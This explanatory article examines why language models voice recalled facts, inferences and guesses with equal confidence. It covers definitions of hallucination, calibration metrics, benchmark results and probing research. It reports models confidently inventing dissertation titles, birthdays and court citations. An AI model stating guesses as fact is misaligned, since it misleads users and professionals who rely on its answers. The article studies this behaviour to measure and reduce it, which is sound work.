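# Why language models state recall, inference and guesswork in the same fluent, confident voice

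## What are hallucination, overconfidence and false coherence, and how does a language model write?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates what is likely to come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They answer questions in fluent, orderly prose even when the answer is wrong. The best-known failure of this sort is hallucination, a plausible false statement presented as fact. Overconfidence is wording, or a stated confidence figure, that expresses more certainty than is justified. False coherence is text that reads as one consistent account although its claims lack support, conflict with each other, or change when the model writes the text again.

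### How a model writes

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English most tokens are whole words; Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score $u_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

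$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin give an example of predicting the next word after "So long and thanks for", with the vocabulary cut to four words. The model converts its scores for "all", "the", "your" and "that" (1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5) into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The program then picks a token. Greedy choice always takes the most probable one, here "all". Random sampling picks each token in proportion to its probability, so "all" comes up about 44 times in 100 and "that" about 8 times. Greedy text tends to be bland and repetitive, and plain sampling sometimes picks something odd, so systems commonly sample after dividing every score by a setting called temperature before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 to 0.95. At 10 the four words are almost equally likely.

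The program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end of the response. This loop is called autoregressive generation. If a user asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a probable token, and once it has been added, "Darwin" is a probable next one. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for all later tokens, just as the user's question does.

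Entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, measures in bits how widely a distribution spreads. The four-word distribution above has an entropy of about 1.75 bits, close to the maximum of 2 for four equally likely words. At a temperature of 0.1, the entropy drops to about 0.3. When entropy is near zero, one option dominates, but that option may still be false. High entropy doesn't always reflect uncertainty about a fact, since "all" and "the" are only different ways to continue the sentence here.

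An experiment in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows the same thing in a real answer. The company set the temperature to zero, which amounts to greedy choice, and prompted a Qwen3 model 1,000 times to describe the physicist Richard Feynman. In theory every answer should have been identical. The model produced 80 different texts. They all agreed for the first 102 tokens, as far as Feynman's place of birth, where 992 went on with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true. (The cause was server load: the number of requests a server handles at once changes the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers, and a tiny difference can tip a near tie.)

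Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that it is mostly a mistake to blame false statements on this word-by-word procedure. They point out that people also produce one word at a time, and that their own statistical analysis of errors applies to any model fitted to the distribution of language, whatever order it writes in. On that view, the explanation lies in the probabilities, which come from training.

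### Pretraining and post-training

In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text, mostly web pages. Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion adjustable numbers, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. At each position, the network assigns probabilities to the next token, and the training program computes a penalty, called the loss, equal to $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave the token that really follows. If "all" follows and the network gave it 0.44, the loss is 0.82 (in natural logarithms); if the network gave it 0.08, the loss is 2.53. The program then adjusts the network's numbers to make the real token more probable. The model picks up facts, grammar, arithmetic and tone of voice this way. For example, to predict well after "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", it has to give "Virginia Woolf" a high probability. The loss has no separate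 term for whether a sentence is true. The result of pretraining is a base model, which continues text.

A base model is a poor assistant. In an early case reproduced by Jurafsky and Martin, a model prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old continued with another instruction, to explain gravity to a six-year-old. Post-training fixes this. Developers first train the model on many instructions paired with suitable responses. Next, people or other models compare two answers to a prompt, and training makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less so. In one such pair, about malaria, the preferred answer quotes a health agency and the rejected one is "I don't know what malaria is." In another, about ketchup, the preferred answer is false. Finally, developers train the model on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems, and reward correct responses.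 The finished assistant still draws one token at a time from a distribution that post-training has changed.

### Four kinds of claim in one voice

Suppose a user asks about Ilse Vannerholt, an invented botanist, and receives this answer:

> Ilse Vannerholt, a botanist who studied mosses, was born in Tartu in 1891 and published a survey of Estonian bogs in 1924. She turned 33 in the year the survey appeared. She wrote it in German, the language of Baltic botany at the time. She gave up research in 1931 after the university refused her a post.

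Suppose too that the training text contained one short entry on Vannerholt, giving her field, her birth and her survey. The opening sentence is then recall, the retrieval of a stored fact. Her age is inference, a claim derived from other claims (1924 minus 1891 is 33). The sentence about German is extrapolation, which extends a pattern (other botanists in the region published in German) to a case the model has no record of. Her departure from research is speculation, a guess with little support, since nothing in the training text indicates when or why she stopped.

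A careful biographer would have written "probably in German" and said they had found no record of how the career ended. The model's answer states the guessed year and the guessed grievance as plainly as the birthplace. Base models can already write like this. In experiments reported in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026), small models with no post-training on human preferences stated fabrications about time machines in the same authoritative tone as real facts.

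A claim can be true or false whether the model recalled it, inferred it or guessed it. A recalled birth year is wrong if the entry was wrong, and the age inferred from it is then wrong too. The guess about 1931 could be right by chance.

### Hallucination and its rival definitions

If Vannerholt stopped work because of illness, the last sentence of the answer is a hallucination. Real examples look similar. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", and Llama gave a third title. Each answer also included a university and a year, and all the titles and years were wrong.

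Researchers disagree about what "hallucination" means. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers studying summarization then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. They distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source can neither confirm nor refute. As models began answering questions without a source document, people increasingly used the word for factual errors. Some writers count any statement grounded in neither the training text nor the prompt, while others count only errors that the model states confidently.

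Whether a sentence counts as a hallucination depends on which of these definitions is used. Suppose the user had also supplied a short article on Vannerholt that does not mention the end of her career. The table shows which versions of the final sentence would then count as hallucinations. In the first three columns, the training text also contains nothing about the end of her career.

| Definition | False, stated flatly | False, but hedged | True by luck | True and in the training text |
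|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | yes | yes | no | no |
| Not supported by the supplied source | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Not grounded in training text or prompt | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Confident error | yes | no | no | no |

Liu and colleagues give an example in which a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would say the reply contradicts the source, while one who studies general question answering would call it correct. Liu and colleagues propose specifying for every test what counts as the true state of the world and which source takes precedence when two disagree.

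This disagreement over definitions affects published results. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors. All but one thought hallucination should be kept separate from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. Comparing scores across benchmarks therefore partly means comparing definitions, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes.

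Some writers prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination", because a hallucination in a person is a false perception and a language model perceives nothing. In clinical use, a confabulation is a false account that fills a gap in memory, with no intent to deceive. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argue for choosing the metaphor carefully in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*. The US standards agency NIST uses "confabulation" in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) and notes that "hallucination" attributes human traits to a machine.

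The newer word, "confabulation", is also used inconsistently. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines a confabulation as a wrong claim that changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts off the sampling. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Kim and colleagues use the word for nearly the opposite, an error that no rephrasing or change of settings corrects. If some rephrasing does correct the error, they call it a semantic illusion.

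### Overconfidence and false coherence

An answer is overconfident if it expresses too much certainty relative to either the truth or the model's intrinsic uncertainty. Over many answers, the first comparison is with the share that turn out right. Researchers estimate intrinsic uncertainty from the model's probabilities or from how much its answers differ when they repeat the question. Suppose that twenty runs of the Vannerholt question blame a refused post six times, illness five times, marriage five times and a move abroad four times. The model's intrinsic uncertainty about her motive is high, but "after the university refused her a post" expresses no uncertainty.

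Suppose all twenty runs name the refused post, and all are wrong. The unhedged wording matches the model's intrinsic state but is too confident given the facts. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call such cases "honest mistakes" and expect that only more knowledge will fix them. When the runs give different answers, a model could in principle hedge or abstain (decline to answer). Under the paper's definition, a properly hedged error is not a hallucination.

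False coherence concerns how claims fit together. The Vannerholt answer reads as a short life story, in which the word "after" links a guessed date and a guessed refusal as cause and effect. Another run would tell an equally tidy story about illness. A longer answer might contradict the claim that she left research in 1931 by mentioning, in the same style, a paper she wrote in 1935. NIST also counts contradictions between statements in the same context as confabulation. *Confabulation* (2024) attributes such text to a "narrative impulse", a tendency to shape the available information into a self-consistent story even when there are too few details. That phrase describes the output well, but it may mislead as an account of the cause. According to *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, people and models both appear to fill gaps and seek coherence, but the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally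 different.

A model can give different answers to the same question even when the answer is only one line long. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. A user who asked once would have seen one definite date, with no sign that asking again would produce a different one.

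### Calibration, discrimination and AUROC

Calibration is agreement between confidence and results. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, on 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, and so on. For a language model the confidence may be a figure it states or one that researchers compute from its probabilities. The usual summary is expected calibration error. Researchers sort $n$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and average the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, giving fuller bins more weight:

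$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with a tie counting as half a win. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

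A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence scores don't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Yona and colleagues imagine a model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. On 100 questions, all its answers fall into one bin, where confidence matches accuracy, so its calibration error is zero. But the two answers in each of the 2,400 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer have the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5. A user can't use the scores to find the 40 wrong answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that developers can produce this result unintentionally, because a method that only predicts overall accuracy pushes calibration error towards zero.

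A model can also separate its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose it reports 90% confidence for each of its 60 right answers and 80% for each of its 40 wrong ones. Its AUROC is 1.0, and anyone who knew to set the cutoff at 85% could discard every error. But its calibration error is 0.38, mostly because the answers marked 80% are never right.

Researchers disagree about whether to put calibration or ranking first. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* treats AUROC as the less useful measure for deployed systems because it ignores whether the confidence scores themselves mean anything. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC for nearly the same reason. The confidence that models state is often badly scaled, and AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers. Someone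 deciding whether to act on a single answer needs the stated confidence to match the chance that the answer is correct. Ranking matters more for picking out errors, and researchers disagree about how well current models can rank their own answers.

Both measures also need answers that someone can mark right or wrong. The four sentences about Vannerholt contain at least eight separate claims, from her birthplace to her reason for leaving, and one confidence figure for the whole passage would not separate a stored fact from a guess. Researchers have to split text like that into claims before they can measure confidence in it, and the score depends partly on how they split it.

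## How often do current models state false things as fact?

On one large test of factual questions in late 2026, the most accurate model gave false answers to about 12 questions in every 100. A more cautious model gave false answers to roughly 2 in 100, but left about a third of the questions or more without a full answer. Both worked from memory, with no web search. The test's own hallucination rates for the two models are about 57% and 4%. These are much further apart because they count false answers as a share of only the questions a model failed to get right, and the more accurate model failed on fewer.

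### What AA-Omniscience measures

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built a test called *AA-Omniscience*. Its 6,000 questions come from academic and industry sources and cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Each question has one reference answer, so there is no need to split long passages into claims.

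The company launched a revised version, 1.1, in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy, along with 600 it had already published, corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong, and added new ones. Models get no tools, so they can't look anything up. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

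Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives this definition:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is 25%, because it gave false answers to 10 of the 40 questions it didn't get right. False answers make up only 10% of all its replies, and about 14% of its 70 definite answers.

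The company also reports accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly) and a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong). The next table gives these measures for the example above and three other invented models.

| Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | False share of all replies | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 30 | 25% | 10% | 50 |
| 90 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 8% | 82 |
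| 20 | 20 | 60 | 25% | 20% | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The model with 90 right answers has by far the worst hallucination rate, though it makes fewer false statements than the model with 60. This is because it rarely abstains, and the rate covers only the ten questions it didn't answer correctly. A model that declines every question gets a perfect rate but is useless.

Something close to that last row occurs in practice. In about September 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed on the first version of the test was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. On version 1.1, another very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Models of that size store few facts, so they probably get these low rates by declining most questions.

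### Scores in late 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads version 1.1 on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67) at its highest effort setting. The 12-point difference means about 12% of its replies are false. Since it missed 21% of the questions, its hallucination rate is about 57%, though rounding in the published figures allows a range of 51% to 63%.

The same arithmetic works for earlier models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%. This implies that 23.8% of its replies were false and that its net score was 43, which matches the published score.

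| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 63.6% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 72.6% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% | 13% |

Artificial Analysis warns against directly comparing scores across versions. But most models score lower on version 1.1 than on version 1, so an easier test is unlikely to explain Fable 5.2's much higher net score.

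Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon share the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 4%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives a more precise figure for Carbon that agrees with the company's rounded one, but it describes the model as "hallucinating at 4.2% on factual questions". That wording suggests 4.2 false answers per 100 questions, but the true number is lower.

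Voss adds that Carbon has the lowest rate among models that get at least 45% of questions right. If so, it missed at most 55 questions in 100 and gave false answers to at most 2.3. Its accuracy also can't be much above 66%, because Fable 5.2 has the three highest net scores, and the lowest of them is 64. Carbon therefore left between about a third and just over half of the questions without a full answer.

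Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a false answer does. If a false answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, Fable 5.2 is the better choice. Carbon becomes the better choice once a false answer does somewhere between 1.2 and 3.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good, depending on where Carbon's accuracy falls in the possible range. Someone drafting quiz questions could reasonably choose Fable 5.2, and a pharmacist checking a dose could reasonably choose Carbon.

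In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported results for OpenAI's GPT-6 family on the first version of the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy rose modestly. At a lower effort setting, Astra had the highest net score on that version, 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but Astra scored higher because it gave fewer false answers.

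### How the rates have changed

When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led, but even the best models scored only slightly above zero because they gave nearly as many false answers as right ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Ten months later, the best net score on the same version was 44.

Hallucination rates did not fall steadily over that period. In mid-2026 they ranged from about 28% for GLM-5.2 to 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, both strong models. Some new models had higher rates than the ones they replaced. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5's net score was 7 points higher than Opus 4.8's, but its hallucination rate was also 14 points higher, at 50%, because it answered more often when uncertain. Fable 5.1 likewise attempted more questions than Fable 5 and got more right, but it also gave more false answers, and the two effects cancelled out in the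 net score.

The 4% rates of the Gemini 4 models are far below that mid-2026 range. The change of test probably accounts for little of the gap. A question that a model answers correctly never enters the denominator of its hallucination rate, so removing easy questions barely affects the figure. The new questions could have a larger effect, but they would have to be very unusual to turn a rate of 28% into one of 4%. (What training might lower the rate is a separate matter, taken up later.)

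Small differences in these rates are less reliable. The Decoder reported a rate of 55% for Fable 5 at the model's launch, while Artificial Analysis reported 63.6% in September. Artificial Analysis tests the same model at several effort settings, which may explain some of the difference. The choice of questions seems to matter less. Across 86 models, net scores on the published and unpublished parts of version 1.1 differed by 0.2 points on average.

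### Questions a model should not be able to answer

AA-Omniscience mixes facts a model has stored with facts it has not. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, concentrated on the second kind. They wrote 3,000 questions, with 750 in each of four groups:

- questions about people, places, works and concepts that the researchers had invented
- questions about events after the model's training data ended
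- questions about real but very obscure facts
- questions about a supplied document from which the researchers had blacked out the answer

They put the questions to 14 models in August 2026, without search, tools or step-by-step reasoning before the answer. They then used fixed rules to sort each reply by its wording. Abstentions and hedged answers counted as restraint, and unqualified answers counted as right or wrong. Unlike the AA-Omniscience rate, the percentages below are shares of all 3,000 questions.

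| Model | Abstained or hedged | Flatly right | Flatly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82% | 5% | 13% |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74% | 10% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57% | 10% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 13% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% | 9% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 9% | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 7% | 65% |

GPT-4o mini stated something false, without any qualification, in reply to almost two questions in three. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, since the researchers chose questions that invite fabrication. The panel also doesn't include the Fable, GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models. Still, every model was given the same questions, and the gap between 11% and 65% is large. Claude 5 Sonnet answers more often than Claude 4 Sonnet, and is both right and wrong more often. Opus 5 differs from Opus 4.8 in the same way.

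When the researchers restored the blacked-out passages, nearly all the models found the answer almost every time. An inability to read the document therefore can't explain why a model made up a value when the passage was missing.

Restraint on one kind of question did not carry over to another. On the researchers' combined score for restraint, avoidance of flat falsehoods and calibration, Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first of the 14 models on invented subjects but eleventh on blacked-out documents. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked tenth on invented subjects and first on the documents. Noticing that a name is unfamiliar and noticing that a page lacks a number may be partly separate abilities, although 14 models are too few to establish this.

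The sorting rules add some error. Two people independently classified 560 of the replies without seeing the automatic labels, and the comparison showed that the rules exaggerate the differences between models. The broad ordering of the models is therefore more reliable than the exact gaps between them.

### Invented references outside the laboratory

Language models invent references in everyday use. Voss reports that a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one, two lawyers submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations, and the sanctions exceeded $110,000.

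The count shows that the errors get past professionals who have good reason to check, but it isn't evidence that models have become worse. The tracker records only bad filings, not those with sound citations, so its total could rise with heavier use even if models invented cases less often. It also doesn't separate errors by models that searched the web from errors by models that relied on memory.

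The sources that models cite can be wrong too. Voss also describes an October 2026 study of AI platforms by the firm First Page Sage, which found that on the three lowest-ranked platforms, cited sources were wrong more often than the answers.

### How the definition changes the ranking

When Claude Fable 5 came out, it had the highest accuracy and net score on AA-Omniscience. The news report *Behold Mythos!* pointed out that the model ranked 15th by hallucination rate. All three rankings used the same replies.

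The ranking can also change with the task. The company Vectara measures how often a model's summary of a document contains something the document doesn't support. GPT-5.5 did better on this test, with a rate of 9.3% against 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to CodingFleet, a website that compared it with AA-Omniscience. But Opus 4.7 ranked ahead of GPT-5.5 on AA-Omniscience's net score, second only to Gemini 3.1 Pro among the models compared. A model that keeps to a supplied text may still be poor at recognizing what it doesn't know.

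Şenol and colleagues' results show a similar reversal. Claude 4.5 Haiku made the fewest flat false statements, but Claude 5 Sonnet had the best combined score because the confidence figures it gave matched its accuracy more closely.

Kim and colleagues count only confident errors as hallucinations. They put each question to a model in 30 paraphrases, with several different instructions and sampling settings. They call an error a semantic illusion if some variant corrects it and a confabulation if none does. But if no variant gets the question right and at least one reply admits doubt, they label the question "expressed uncertainty" and don't count it as a hallucination, even if other replies were confident and wrong.

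Suppose a model states a wrong birth year as fact, gives wrong years again for 29 paraphrases of the question, and answers "I don't know" to the thirtieth. AA-Omniscience, which grades one reply, would record a hallucination. Kim and colleagues would classify the question under expressed uncertainty, although a user who asked it in the original wording would have received a confident falsehood. If a model instead abstains at first but answers correctly when someone rephrases the question, AA-Omniscience would record an abstention, while their definition, read literally, would make this a semantic illusion.

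The scheme is better suited to diagnosing why a model fails than to estimating how often a user will meet a false statement. Kim and colleagues used it to re-test 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucination, on two models. The methods for reducing errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations, which is consistent with the idea that the model has stored the correct fact in the case of semantic illusions. The detection methods flagged replies that expressed uncertainty more often than they flagged either kind of confident error. A detector can therefore score well largely by flagging replies that already express doubt, while missing more of the confident false answers.

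## Can a reader tell from the text whether a claim was recalled, worked out or guessed?

A reader usually can't tell, because the text contains only the chosen words. At each step, the network gives every token a probability and the program picks one. The program keeps no record of whether a stored fact, a calculation or a familiar pattern made that token probable. A model can add "probably" or "I worked this out from her birth year", but it produces those words by the same process, and they may be wrong about where the claim came from.

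### Different routes to the same word

*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The reader sees the same word whether the model had stored the children's author's birthplace, extended the pattern that people with Swedish-sounding names are often born in Sweden, or made a lucky guess with little to go on.

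Inference is just as hard to spot. In the invented biography of the botanist Ilse Vannerholt, the model worked out her age by subtracting 1891 from 1924. If the training text had included an obituary that gave her age, the model could have written the same sentence from memory.

Researchers can also misjudge how a model reached an answer. Earlier work on how models recall facts had used 1,209 prompts that an older model, GPT-2 XL, completes correctly. Saynova and colleagues examined these prompts and judged that 510 of the correct answers probably relied on cues such as names, and that 365 concerned subjects so obscure that the model had probably never memorized the fact.

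They then collected cleaner examples for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. For extrapolation they used made-up people, about whom a model can't have stored anything. They treated a prediction as a guess if it changed when they reworded the prompt. For recall they required a correct, stable answer about a popular subject, with no cue in the prompt that hinted at the answer. Next they disrupted each network's processing of the subject's name and restored the original activity piece by piece, to see which pieces brought the prediction back.

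The patterns differed enough for a small classifier to sort cases from these measurements into recall, extrapolation, guesswork and ordinary text with 72% to 78% accuracy, where chance would give 25%. So recall, extrapolation and guesswork leave different traces inside the network even when they produce the same word. The labels come from indirect tests, and some are probably wrong.

### Why token probability is a poor substitute

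Some systems let a user see the probability the model gave each token. A low probability can be a sign of guesswork, but Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* that it often just means several words would have fit. Suppose a model writes "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of Finland", having given "Finland" a probability of 5%. That is a good reason for suspicion, and the lake is in fact in Sweden. But if the model writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes", having given "lakes" 5%, the other 95% may have gone to "landscapes", "cities" and "people", which would also have been reasonable.

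Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as not knowing which country Vänern is in, and more training can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the many acceptable ways to continue a text. For example, many nouns can follow "beautiful", so more training can't remove the uncertainty about which one comes next.

To study the difference in ordinary prose, Ahdritz and colleagues ran a small model, LLaMA 7B, and a much larger one from the same family on Wikipedia articles too new to be in either model's training text. They counted a token as knowable if the small model was uncertain about it and the large one was almost certain, and as unknowable if both were uncertain. In a passage about the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, for example, the small model's top candidates for the first name of his supervisor, Max Born, were "Max", "Arnold" and "Albert", while the large model was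 far less uncertain.

The small model's internal activity separates doubt about facts from doubt about wording far better than the entropy of its output does. The main test used only tokens on which the small model had an entropy between 2 and 3 bits, so its total uncertainty was about the same for both kinds of doubt. A classifier that used only this entropy had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance. A linear probe, which classifies tokens by a weighted sum of numbers from inside the small model, reached 0.93 to 0.94. Probes trained only on Wikipedia text scored between 0.79 and 0.88 on computer code, forum posts and European Parliament proceedings.

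This was an easy version of the task because it left out tokens on which the large model was moderately uncertain. Including them lowered accuracy from about 85% to about 75%. The large model is also an imperfect stand-in for the truth. If it assigns high probability to a popular misconception, the method treats the misconception as a knowable fact. And since the small model was uncertain about every token in the test, the result doesn't extend to errors the small model makes with near-zero entropy.

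Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs neither a large model nor a probe. They put a candidate answer into the prompt, as though it came from an earlier document, and ran the original sentence again. If the model lacks a fact, adding "Vänern is the largest lake in Norway" should make it much more likely to write "Norway". If the sentence simply has many good endings, as with "Sweden has beautiful landscapes", the model should still give other nouns a reasonable probability. For LLaMA 7B this gave AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71, against 0.52 to 0.56 for entropy. The method failed on Pythia, another family of models, which seemed to repeat whatever was in the prompt.

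### Memory or the supplied document?

People often give a model a document, or let it search for one, so that they can trust the answer. But if the document repeats something the model has already stored, an answer from memory looks just like an answer from the document. Yu, Xing and colleagues looked for an internal sign of the difference in nine variants of the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models (*The Attribution Blind Spot*, May 2026).

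Researchers ran each model on short Wikipedia passages, once with the passage in the prompt and once without it, and measured how the model's internal activity shifted. A classifier then used the shift to separate passages that had probably been in the training text from passages the researchers treated as new, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.95, depending on the model. Standard measures based on the probability the model assigned to the passage reached 0.55 to 0.60. Comparing the two outputs and their token probabilities, which is closer to what an outsider could do, averaged 0.58.

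The classifier detects whether a document was in the training data. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't determine which source the model used for a given sentence. A model may have seen an article in training and still copy the answer from the prompt.

The classifier may also not detect training data reliably. The familiar passages dated from before March 2017 and the supposedly new ones from after February 2018, so it may have picked up differences between older and newer articles. The models came out years later, so they may have been trained on some of the "new" passages too. On a second benchmark, MIMIR, the signal fell to near chance, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in where MIMIR's two sets of documents came from, which is puzzling because such a mismatch would normally make the sets easier to tell apart.

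Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) ran a more direct test in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, using Wikipedia passages chosen and edited so that the source of each answer was certain. If a model could produce a name without help, they removed the name from the passage, so the model had to use memory. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the model had to read it. Probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters identified the source with an F1 score (which penalizes both misses and false alarms, with 1.0 as perfect) of up to 0.96. Classifiers given only the wording of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67.

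Such a probe might only detect whether the model has stored the fact, regardless of which source the model uses. Brink and colleagues tested this by asking about stored facts with the relevant passage present, and the probe attributed 87% of those answers to the passage. When they paired stored facts with irrelevant passages, it attributed 92% to memory. Its score dropped to 0.72 when an unrelated paragraph happened to contain the answer.

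Knowing whether an answer came from memory or from the supplied context would help a reader only to a degree. Models made more mistakes when they used the wrong source, up to about 70% more when they relied on a misleading passage instead of memory, but many answers from the right source were wrong too. Other techniques for tracing answers to their sources do much worse than these probes. According to *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), existing methods perform near chance at distinguishing memory from context when the context overlaps with what the model already knows.

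### Asking the model where a claim came from

A reader who can't inspect the model's internals can still ask it for its source. To investigate what determines the reply, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, gave four open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters a one-sentence document and a question such as "What is the capital of France?" The models answered "Paris" whether the document stated the fact or was about snow on the hills. When asked for the source, they named the document in the first case and their own knowledge in the second.

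A model could produce that reply by looking back at the document. To test this, the researchers altered the key-value cache, which holds the intermediate results that a model stores for every token and uses when it writes later ones. After a model had answered, but before they asked about the source, they replaced the document's stored results with those of a different document. The reply about the source never changed, although the model could quote the new document when asked.

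They then left the document alone and swapped the stored results belonging to the question and answer between two runs where that text was identical. This time the reply changed in every case, on all four models. So the models' reports depended on something that isn't in the words of the question and answer.

The experiment doesn't establish that such reports are accurate. The researchers kept only runs in which the model gave the expected source. And when a document confirms something the model has stored, nobody knows which of the two the model used, so "the document" is only the expected reply. The stored results may record that a relevant document was available rather than that the model relied on it.

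Models can also fail at the much simpler task of keeping track of which words they wrote themselves. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (July 2026), Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard adapted a psychological test of whether people can tell what they imagined from what they perceived. They tested six open models on a series of word pairs. The user supplied both words in some pairs, and the model had to make up the second word in others. The model then had to identify who supplied the second word.

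When the question came within the same trial, all six models identified their own words 100% of the time. Results for supplied words varied, partly because some models failed to copy the word correctly. In a second experiment, the models went through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources. Average accuracy fell to 47.6% for their own words and 66.4% for supplied ones.

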